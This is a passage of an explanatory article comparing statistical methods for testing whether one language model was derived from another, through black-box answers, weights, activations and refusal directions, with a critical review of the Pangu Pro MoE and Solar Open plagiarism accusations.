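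An owner would need 19 retrained copies to reach a p-value of 0.05 by ranking alone. Repeating 1% of the training for each copy of a model like the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 would cost about $22,000 a copy, or more than $400,000 in total. Fine-tuning also weakens the method. For the tiny models, even 32,000 tokens weren't enough once the fine-tuning data amounted to 1% of the pretraining documents. A thief who adapts a large model to one task would use much less fine-tuning data relative to the pretraining data, so the method might work better in that case, but the only large models the researchers tested were unmodified.

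None of these methods gives a dependable answer from two or three short posts. An investigator can combine posts from many accounts to get enough text, but only by assuming that the same model wrote all of them, which may itself be in dispute. Even a clear result would indicate only that the posts came from the base model or one of its descendants, not which one.

### What the tests need, and who can run them

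| Test | From the suspect | From the candidate base | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | First token of the answer to 500–3,000 prompts | Answers to the same prompts | Well-chosen control models |
| Training order, with prompts (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities for 100,000 to 5 million passages, or sampled tokens | Training text and its order | An unrelated reference model, preferably a close one |
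| Training order, by matching phrases | More than a million tokens of published text | Training text and its order | A searchable index of the training text |
| Training order, by retraining | A few hundred tokens or more of published text | Training text and a late checkpoint | Many partly retrained copies |

Testing next-token agreement can take fewer prompts if the investigator chooses them well. Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 random prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the base models. This cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy, although the formula for the p-value no longer strictly applies to prompts chosen this way.

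Many companies keep a base model's weights private but sell access to its answers. An outsider can still compare next tokens with such a model, because the test needs only answers from it. If the developer has never offered the base model to anyone, only the developer can run a test. Its own earlier models would then make good controls if it trained them separately, since they probably learned from much of the same data.

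An outsider who doesn't have the true base model may get a misleading answer, such as Llama 2 for a descendant of Miqu. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes returning a set of possible relatives instead of a single parent. The method repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, adding each one it finds to the set and stopping when there are no more. The set should then contain all the true relatives with a probability the investigator chooses beforehand. This suits models with several ancestors better, but it still can't identify a relative that isn't among the candidates.

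### Results on shared benchmarks

Researchers usually test a new method on models they have collected themselves, which makes results hard to compare. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, LeaFBench. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which shares some authors with *SoK*, LeaFBench contains 149 variants of seven base-model families with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Some are fine-tuned, merged or distilled models, and others are the same model run with different instructions or settings.

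The most useful score for an accusation is the share of related models that a method detects when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. Even a 1% error rate produces many false matches when someone screens thousands of models. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% on LeaFBench for its own method, against 25% to 37% for five other black-box methods. A method that reads the model's internal activations detected 63%, and *SELF* (2025), which compares weights, reports 98% on a version of the benchmark with 65 models.

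SetPrint measures how a model reacts to typing errors. The researchers take four programming questions and make four copies of each, swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They collect ten answers to every version, or 200 from each model, and use a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average change in meaning that misspelling i causes is rᵢ, scaled to a standard length. The score compares these changes in the source model S and the suspect T, after subtracting each model's average change r̄:

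score = average over i of (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

The score is high if the same misspelling shifts both models' answers in the same direction. Han and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, where 50% is guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the two models' reactions were matched by misspelling, 49% when the researchers shuffled one model's reactions across all four questions, and 75% when they shuffled them only among misspellings of the same question. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how a model reacts to changes in a particular question, and only a little from how it reacts to each misspelling.

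The strongest black-box result of 2026 comes from Stemma, which compares models' decisions. Zhang and colleagues pick 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, that the source model answers confidently but wrongly and an unrelated model answers differently. Correct answers are weak evidence of descent because good models share them, but an unusual mistake is much more likely to be inherited. They ask each question with its options in four different orders, which makes 160 prompts. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the source gave the same answer as the source to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. With 40 questions picked at random, the figures were 32 and 21.

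On a benchmark of 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at the 1% false-positive level. The best two of four rival methods, one of them Nikolić and colleagues' test, detected 19.4%. Much of this gap is due to prompt formats. Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to the raw pretrained models and used chat markers for the assistants, and next-token agreement is apparently unreliable when formats differ. On the measure of accuracy that Han and colleagues used, Nikolić and colleagues' test scored 56% with mixed formats and 99% when every model received plain text, slightly above Stemma's 97%. An investigator who can send the suspect plain text may do well with the simpler test, but Stemma looks much safer if the service adds its own instructions.

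Zhang and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, and I expect the margin to shrink when others run the tests. The method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* found more than 81% of descendants in its developers' own study but only 7% of the related pairs here. Still, their benchmark doesn't seem easy, since the method from *Reading Between the Lines* detected 37% of related models on LeaFBench and only 19% here. Nobody seems to have published results for Stemma on LeaFBench.

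The 1% level is also less exact than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, so 1% allows six false matches, and a handful of cases determine the cut-off. They and Han and colleagues both calculated the detection rate at the cut-off that suited the benchmark's own data, whereas a real investigator has to choose one before seeing the suspect model. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using a test based on the number of tokens a service reports for each prompt, which reveals how the service splits up text. The test was perfect on the models used to develop it. With the cut-off fixed and a new set of models, only half of the cases could be tested, and the test identified half of the related pairs among those.

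Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against a thief who tries to hide the model's origin. Stemma is more vulnerable because its questions come from a public set, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions and advise against accusing anyone based on a Stemma score alone. The training-order test would be harder to evade this way because the owner can draw new passages from anywhere in the training data, and the thief doesn't know their order.

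## Comparing the weights of two models

An investigator with white-box access can compare the suspect model's weights directly with those of a candidate base model. If the suspect model is public, the investigator only has to download it. A platform that hosts models for its customers already has their files. If the model is on a private server, the police would have to seize the machine or a court would have to order the operator to hand over a copy. *SELF*, the source of one of the methods below, describes a formal investigation in which the owner first suspects a model because of its behaviour, and a trusted third party then gets temporary access to the weights of both models.

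The third party needs the weights of both models to compare them, and the owner may be as reluctant as the accused to hand over a secret model. Some methods reduce a model to a small fingerprint (4,096 numbers for SELF) that the owner could supply instead, but the third party would then need assurance that the owner had computed it honestly.

LoRA often changes only some of a model's matrices, and after merging, the others remain identical to the base model's. No separate training run would reproduce millions of numbers exactly, so these matches show a shared origin without any statistical analysis. Full fine-tuning and quantisation change nearly every number, so the investigator has to decide how similar the weights must be to count as evidence of a shared origin.

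### Why a direct comparison can mislead

The obvious measure is cosine similarity. The investigator lists each model's weights in order and calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for lists with nothing in common. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried this on models from seven families. It averaged 0.91 for true descendants and 0.03 for unrelated models, which looks like an excellent test. But when they reordered the internal parts of Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the original and the reordered copy was only 0.04, although the two models compute the same thing.

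Each layer of a language model contains a block of *hidden units*. Each unit uses its own row of weights to compute a number from the block's input, then multiplies that number by its own column of weights in the next matrix. The block adds up the results, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so the units can swap places, along with their rows and columns, without changing the model's answers. This is called *permutation symmetry*. A block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, which can be arranged in so many equivalent orders that the number of them has more than 53,000 digits.

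Suppose a tiny block has two units with input weights 3 and −1. Swapping the units changes the list of weights to −1 and 3 but doesn't change what the block computes. The cosine similarity of the two lists is (−3 − 3)/10 = −0.6, so a low similarity can't rule out that one model was derived from the other.

Other measures can make unrelated models look alike. Developers use similar designs and training methods, so summary statistics, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, often follow similar patterns. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested a method that compares these patterns. The method's scores for models from separate developers overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. Statistics that unrelated models may share also came up in the public disputes over Pangu Pro MoE and Solar Open.

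A raw score is also hard to interpret on its own. Earlier researchers found that the distance between a model and its descendant was sometimes larger than the distance between two unrelated models, so an investigator needs to know what score to expect if the models are unrelated.

### Permuted copies as a control

Permutation symmetry can supply that expected score. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers. Two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers, so the test is for derivation, not distillation.

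A developer training a model from scratch starts with random weights, and standard training methods treat every hidden unit alike. The order of the units is therefore random. If the same starting weights had been assigned to the units in a different order, training on the same data would have produced the same model with its units rearranged. Fine-tuning starts with an already trained model and keeps its units in the same order.

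The owner first scores how similar the suspect is to the owner's model. The owner then makes T copies of that model, shuffles the hidden units of each at random and scores every copy against the suspect. If k copies score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

This is the formula from Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test, with shuffled units in place of shuffled data. With 99 copies, the p-value is 0.05 if four copies match or beat the original, and 0.01, the smallest possible value, if none do.

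The error rate is exact, however the suspect model was made. It depends on assumptions about only the owner's model, so the owner doesn't have to trust the accused developer's account of how the suspect model was trained. These assumptions hold for the usual training methods, but would fail if, for example, a developer had trained each unit at a different speed according to its position.

A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for an accusation of theft, and making the millions of shuffled copies of a large model needed for a much smaller p-value would take too much computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method. For each layer, they find the one-to-one pairing that best matches the units of one model with those of the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should mostly pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing is random if the models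 are independent. The rank correlation between the paired positions gives a p-value without shuffling. With 14,336 units, a correlation of 0.05 or more would occur by chance about once in a billion times.

They then combine the layers' p-values using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Weak evidence accumulates quickly this way. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be below 2 in 100 million.

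Zhu and colleagues tested 21 published models that share the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama and come from six separately trained families. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the faster tests identified all of them, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). The related models included Code Llama and its descendant Llemma, a mathematics model trained on about 700 billion more tokens than Llama 2.

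They also found a p-value below that limit for Miqu and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which supports the account by Mistral's chief executive of the leaked model. The p-values for two other models of the same size, compared with Llama 2, were 0.54 and 0.57.

To check for false matches, the researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different data order. They ran four tests at four points in the training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Similar data had caused false matches in the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues, but didn't seem to do so in these tests. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 received, so the check gives little evidence of how the version without a guarantee would behave on fully trained models. The exact tests don't need this check.

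A small p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama are not independent, for example, because both descend from Llama 2. An owner whose model has a public ancestor, as Mistral's had, therefore needs separate evidence that the suspect model also has the changes the owner made to that ancestor.

### Models with a different architecture

The exact tests require two models of the same shape with their hidden units in the same order. If someone has reordered the units, the tests will probably miss a true descendant, but their false-match rate still won't exceed the stated rate. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version for models with reordered units or a changed architecture.

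In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights. One set produces a signal, and the other produces a gate that controls how much of the signal gets through. The second version runs the same text through both models, pairs up their units once by gate values and once by signal values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the units keeps each unit's gate and signal together, so in a descendant both pairings should still match each unit with the same partner. In unrelated models, there is no obvious reason for the pairings to agree.

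This version of the test has no guaranteed error rate, because two models might, in principle, learn some similar units independently, and both pairings could then match them. On the 141 independent pairs among the 21 models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. All the related pairs scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm that this is the actual probability of a false match. Even if none of them crosses a cut-off, the true rate of false matches could still be about 2%, and these pairs involve only 21 models.

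This version can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by *pruning* Llama 3.1 8B (removing some of its parts) and then training the result further. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers Meta reused in the smaller one. It also showed that the 8,192 hidden units Meta kept in the first layer were spread across the original 14,336.

For older designs without gates, the researchers first train small gated blocks to imitate the original blocks. Using only the first layer, they linked GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2 with a score of 10⁻⁶³, and to GPT2_PMC, whose name suggests training on medical papers, with a score of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹. Three pairs of independent models scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

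### Spectral fingerprints

Spectral methods avoid the problem of order by comparing quantities that reordering leaves unchanged. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its *singular values*. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and swapping its rows doesn't change them. Singular values are also fairly stable under fine-tuning. If training changes W to W + ΔW, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW.

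SELF examines the first eight layers of a model, which fine-tuning tends to change least. In each layer, it takes the two matrices used to determine which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and multiplies them together in two ways. It keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues (a related kind of stretching factor) of the other. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their lists of values, after scaling.

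The method's developers used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B as source models. Quantised copies were at distances below 0.02 from their source, and the official chat versions were below 1. Code Llama was at 12.7, and a version of Qwen trained heavily on code was at 21.0. The nearest unrelated model was at 34.5. The developers set the cut-off at 24 after seeing the gap between 21.0 and 34.5. In a later comparison, a drastically pruned descendant of Llama 2 was at 23.3, just close enough to be correctly classed as related. They don't report testing the cut-off on a fresh set of models.

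SELF also placed three models, which DeepSeek describes as distilled, within 5 of the Qwen and Llama models they started from. As with Alpaca, this correctly identifies the models they were derived from, because DeepSeek's larger model supplied only the training text.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compress a model much further, to eight numbers. They take the largest singular values of each layer's gate matrix, scale them to shares s₁, s₂, … that add up to 1, and calculate

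f = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ)

f is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix does most of its stretching. If 128 singular values are equal, f is 128, and if one is much larger than the rest, f is close to 1. He and colleagues average f within each of eight groups of neighbouring layers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight averages.

The method separated related from unrelated models in all of the first 29 pairs. Ordinary descendants scored at least 0.97, pruned, quantised and distilled ones at least 0.91, and unrelated models at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a cut-off of 0.9 detected 27 of the 30 related pairs but also wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. He and colleagues describe 0.9 as only an empirical operating point.

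At a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows no false matches among the 90 unrelated pairs, the method found 83% of related pairs when it kept 64 singular values but only 43% when it kept 128. Both settings had given perfect results on the 29 pairs. Eight numbers may be too few, since any two lists that rise steadily from the first layers to the last will be strongly correlated.

Chen and colleagues use an even simpler quantity, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. Squaring and summing the singular values instead gives the same result, so the matrix doesn't need to be decomposed. They calculate this quantity for seven kinds of matrix in every layer and correlate the resulting sequences between two models. In tests on more than 110 pairs, fine-tuned descendants scored close to 1, models of different sizes from one series scored lower, and models from separate developers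 scored lower still. They set the boundaries between these three groups using the average scores of the same pairs.

Pairs made up of a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model had an average score of 0.48, higher than pairs from separate developers but lower than pairs from a single series. A middling score may therefore mean that two models share a developer or a training recipe, but not weights. The score is useful for sorting models into families, but only scores near the top of the range suggest that one model was derived from the other.

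Scores near the maximum are little help in judging how close a descendant is to its parent, so Chen and colleagues also compare the directions in which the matrices stretch. For Llama 3.1 8B, this second score fell from 0.98 after fine-tuning on a tenth of the Alpaca dataset to 0.89 after fine-tuning on all of it. Between Qwen3-4B and the official version that reasons at length, it was 0.18. A low score can therefore result from extensive further training, so this measure is useful for comparing models known to be related but not for testing whether two models are related.

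### Similar responses to the same inputs

Representation methods compare the two models' activations on the same few hundred texts. The activations of two models don't correspond one to one, so the usual method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first measures how similar each model's activations are for every pair of texts. It then measures how closely these similarities match between the two models. REEF, a well-known method of this kind, uses 200 texts and a threshold of 0.5, below which scores suggest that the models are unrelated.

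Tang and colleagues found two problems with using CKA this way. The first is that it gives high scores to pure noise when there are few texts and many activations per text. Two sets of random numbers for 200 texts, with 8,192 numbers per text, scored 0.976. Long random lists are almost all unlike each other, so each text resembles only itself in both sets, and this shared pattern produces a high score. A corrected formula lowered the score to 0.001.

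With the corrected formula, REEF still gives unrelated models high similarity scores. Seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, with an average of 0.69. When the researchers kept the architectures but replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. The similarity therefore seems to come mostly from a combination of architecture and training. Training probably contributes because models that learn from similar text come to organise it in similar ways. The corrected formula also rated one Qwen3 model as closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

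Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which measures how the activations change from layer to layer. For each text and layer, it records the size of the change relative to the activations themselves, how that differs from the previous layer, and how far the activations have moved since the start. They compared it with five other methods on 56 models from seven families, including chat versions, adapters, quantised and distilled models, and merged models, which combine the weights of several parents.

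| Method | What it compares | Average for descendants | Average for unrelated models | Descendants detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights in their given order | 0.91 | 0.03 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weight products that reordering can't change | 0.93 | 0.00 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.89 | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations for chosen concepts | 0.90 | 0.69 | 100% | 2.1% |
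| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 0.99 | 0.75 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 0.89 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, taken from earlier work, for all six methods. TrFP's result is therefore more convincing than if they had chosen the cut-off to suit it, although they did compare different combinations of its measurements on the same models. The cut-off also puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage, since its averages suggest that a higher one might work much better.

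TrFP scored above 0.99 for all six fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2, including Llemma. The scores were at least 0.88 for pruned models, 0.83 for quantised ones and 0.80 for a merged model and its three parents. TrFP produced no false matches among 672 unrelated pairs, but these pairs cover only 21 combinations of model families. If each combination counts as one observation, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence.

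Published scores for the same method and models can also differ widely. Tang and colleagues report a PCS score of 0.53 for Llama 2 and Code Llama, and almost exactly 1 for Llama 2 and the mathematics model WizardMath. SELF lists 0.01 and 0.03 for the same pairs, taken from the paper that introduced REEF. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from how each group handled tokens added to the vocabulary. Both sides in a dispute would need to agree on the exact calculation before seeing the result.

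### The direction of refusal

Training chat models to refuse harmful requests leaves a recognisable pattern in their activations. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses this pattern to identify a model's family. At each layer, the method takes the model's average activation over about 5,000 harmful prompts and subtracts its average over about 5,000 harmless ones, which gives a direction. It then averages the directions over the middle layers and compares models by cosine similarity. These differences are between two kinds of text in one model, whereas the activation differences used to read a model's task are between two models on the same text.

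Xu and Sheng tested seven base models with 2 to 70 billion weights. Similarity to the base was at least 0.97 for quantised models, 0.80 for adapters, 0.68 for full fine-tunes and 0.67 for merged models. Every pair among eight separately trained models scored below 0.1. The researchers correctly matched all 76 derivatives they tested to one of six possible families.

REEF also scores 100% in Xu and Sheng's comparison of methods on 48 derivatives, although it didn't recognise any unrelated pair as unrelated in Tang and colleagues' test. These results are compatible because Xu and Sheng's test only required choosing the right family from a list that always included it. Xu and Sheng suggest a cut-off of 0.2 for rejecting models from outside the list, but they chose it from the gap in their own results and didn't test it on new models.

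The method's main weakness is that it depends on safety training. For two models whose makers had undone that training, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, still well above the scores of unrelated models. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering, but a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, so a low score doesn't show what caused it. The method is also poorly suited to cases where a thief starts from a raw pretrained model, which may never have learned to refuse anything.

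Xu and Sheng didn't test attempts to disguise this fingerprint. Researchers who tested such attempts on other fingerprinting methods generally found that large changes to a fingerprint also damaged the model, but they tried only some of the ways a thief might disguise one.

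## Two public accusations: Pangu Pro MoE and Solar Open

In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built its new language model, Pangu Pro MoE, from one of Alibaba's. Six months later the head of a South Korean start-up claimed that Upstage, another Korean company, had built Solar Open from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Both accusers compared publicly available weights, and each relied mainly on a single statistic.

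The accusers in both cases alleged undisclosed reuse, not theft of secret weights. Alibaba and Zhipu AI had published the supposed base models under licences that let others modify and reuse them. Huawei and Upstage said they had trained their models from scratch. If that was false, they had misled the public and failed to credit another developer's work.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights and uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each layer has many separate blocks of hidden units, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

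On 4 July an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Pangu showed "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost. The Decoder reported that the paper had disappeared from GitHub but survived in the Internet Archive. It is also available as Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which lists six authors from an "Honest AGI Community" and no university or company.

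Yoon and colleagues argue that Huawei *upcycled* Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into an MoE and training the result further. Their evidence comes from four matrices in each layer, called Q, K, V and O, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which reduces Qwen's 14 billion weights to 192 numbers, four for each of its 48 layers. For each matrix type, they then correlated Pangu's sequence of numbers with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, and averaged 0.927.

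The accusers' case is stronger than that reduction might suggest. They compared twelve models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The pattern persisted in several models with a known parent, including Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and an MoE that Alibaba openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models. The weights outside the attention matrices also followed similar curves in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, but not in two Qwen models that Yoon and colleagues compared as a control.

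The best support for the statistic came from other researchers. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested it on LeaFBench, the shared benchmark of seven model families. It detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, far more than the best black-box methods. But Zhang and Goldstein note that LeaFBench contains no models enlarged from smaller ones, the kind of model HonestAGI accused Huawei of making.

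### Huawei's denial and the technical objections

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global reported that the lab also acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, which it said it had done according to the rules. Acknowledging this doesn't concede the accusation, because code determines what calculations a model performs, and two developers can run the same code with weights from entirely separate training.

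Based only on weight statistics, Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and think that the main contributors were probably aware of misconduct. They cite no internal documents or testimony, although the word "whistle-blowers" in the South China Morning Post's headline, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, suggests inside knowledge. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, which disclosed this in the article.)

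Yoon and colleagues say they calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual p-value for a correlation only tests whether two sequences are completely unrelated. With 48 layers, a correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 4%. Most pairs in their comparison would therefore count as significantly similar, which shows only that the weights of many models follow similar trends from layer to layer.

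They also treat O's correlation, the highest of all, as evidence of descent, because output matrices usually change more than the others during further training. But if O changes most, a descendant should resemble its parent least there, so the high correlation seems to be evidence against descent. It may instead mean that O matrices tend to be similar even in models trained independently.

Zhang and Goldstein trained small models from different random starting weights. They found no significant match between the models' token tables, but comparisons of the attention matrices showed some block-like patterns. They suggest that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features without inheriting any weights.

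Chen and colleagues later ran the most useful check of the statistic, applying it to models of known origin, though not to Pangu. Of their 27 pairs from separate developers, five scored above 0.927. The highest score was 0.956, for Llama 2 7B and a 7-billion-weight model from DeepSeek. All five pairs included a model from Mistral or DeepSeek, whose models Yoon and colleagues had not tested.

If these scores are on the same scale as Pangu's, about 19% of unrelated pairs score at least as high as Pangu and Qwen. But Chen and colleagues may have used a different scale. They label the scores in one chart as normalised to between 0 and 1, so they may have converted each correlation r to (1 + r)/2. Pangu's 0.927 would then become 0.964, and none of the 27 unrelated pairs would reach it. The conversion would also explain why no pair scored below 0.48.

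Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B scored 0.984, a correlation of at least 0.968 on either scale. Meta trained these two models separately, so a correlation higher than Pangu's can occur without shared weights, which counts against the accusation. However, the two Llama models had the same developer and training recipe, and Huawei and Alibaba would be expected to have less in common.

Chen and colleagues also found that models with the same base scored at least 0.997, well above Pangu's figure on either scale. If Pangu does descend from Qwen, much longer training might explain its lower correlation. According to Yoon and colleagues, Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), gives 13 trillion training tokens, about 19 times as many as Llemma's training after Llama 2. But to show that a heavily retrained descendant would score 0.927, the accusers needed known descendants with similar amounts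 of training. Their closest example is Alibaba's own upcycled model, for which they describe similar curves without giving a correlation.

### A more direct test

Zhang and Goldstein's own method seems much better suited to this dispute because it compares individual weights instead of their spread. Each model has a table with one row of weights per token. The researchers take the rows for the tokens both models share and calculate the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. If one model descends from the other, almost no rotation should be needed, apart from a possible reordering of the columns. If the models started from separate random weights, the rotation should be random too.

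For rows of n numbers, the researchers measure how close the rotation is to a simple reordering with a score c, which can be at most n. The probability of a score that high by chance is roughly at most

p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for every possible reordering. Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), and Zhang and Goldstein tested whether replacing the tokenizer hides a model's origin. They gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and an empty token table, then trained it on 12 billion tokens. The method still detected the model's origin, with c at about 326 for n = 896 and a p-value of around 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. It also linked Alibaba's upcycled MoE to its parent.

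Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a chart comparing 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin". They don't draw a conclusion about Pangu's origin when they discuss the chart, and they say the method isn't designed for direct accusations. The weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are both public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison without either company's help.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

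The Korean dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' *LayerNorm* parameters. Each of these parameters scales one number in a layer's input, and together they help keep the model's activations within a workable range.

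When the accusation was made, Upstage was one of five teams in a government-backed project to develop Korean foundation models, and Digital Today reported that the first evaluation results were due soon. Upstage had used computing power obtained through the project, so a finding that it had adapted a Chinese model would have been very damaging.

Ko had other reasons for suspicion. The two models were similar in size, with 100 billion and 106 billion weights, and both had rows of 4,096 numbers and nearly the same number of layers. Solar's code also resembled Zhipu AI's. In a Hugging Face thread titled *关于Solar-Open-100B模型源码注释引用来源的疑问* ("Questions about the source cited in Solar-Open-100B's code comments"), a user pointed out that the code file credited an ordinary version of GLM-4 but looked more like the MoE version.

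Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied taking another model's code and manipulating the licence. Kim told reporters that Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make Solar easier to run, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. As with Pangu, similar code could not show where the weights came from.

### Why unrelated LayerNorm parameters look alike

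Developers normally set every LayerNorm parameter to 1 at the start of training. Training changes the values, but they mostly stay positive, and two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they are uncorrelated.

Take two lists of four numbers:

a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)

b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00. The squares of each list add up to 4.04, so

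cosine similarity = 4.00 / (√4.04 × √4.04) ≈ 0.99

Both lists have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying these entry by entry gives 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0, so the cosine similarity of the deviations is exactly 0. The original similarity of 0.99 came entirely from the shared mean. (Cosine similarity after subtracting the means is the ordinary correlation coefficient.)

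The cosine similarity between a and b stays between 0.98 and 1 no matter how b's four numbers are ordered, so a score of 0.99 is hardly evidence that particular entries match.

For longer lists with unrelated deviations, the expected similarity is about

1 / √((1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²))

where v₁ and v₂ are each list's standard deviation divided by its mean. If both are 0.23, the similarity is about 0.95. The lists don't need the same mean, because multiplying a whole list by a positive number doesn't change its cosine similarity with anything.

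### Sionic AI's revised analysis

Sionic AI later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, that explained this effect and compared Solar and GLM with two other models. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. Phi-3.5-MoE is a separately developed Microsoft model with rows of the same length.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
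| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Solar–GLM figure is an average over layers. Sionic AI gives the original claim as 0.99, while press reports give 96.8%. Neither figure would be unusual for unrelated models. Phi was more similar to both Solar and GLM than those two were to each other.

For lists of 4,096 numbers, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.016 in either direction, so 0.01 is no evidence of a relationship. Sionic AI also compared layers in different positions. If Solar descended from GLM without rearrangement, Solar's layer 10 should match GLM's layer 10 much better than GLM's layer 30. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for the rest, and the correlations were close to zero in both cases.

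INTELLECT-3 is an example of a real match. Its LayerNorm parameters correlate almost perfectly with the original model's, even after fine-tuning. Sionic AI found that over 90% of the values in the first three layers had changed, mostly by very small amounts, so the correlation wasn't just a result of the developers leaving these parameters alone.

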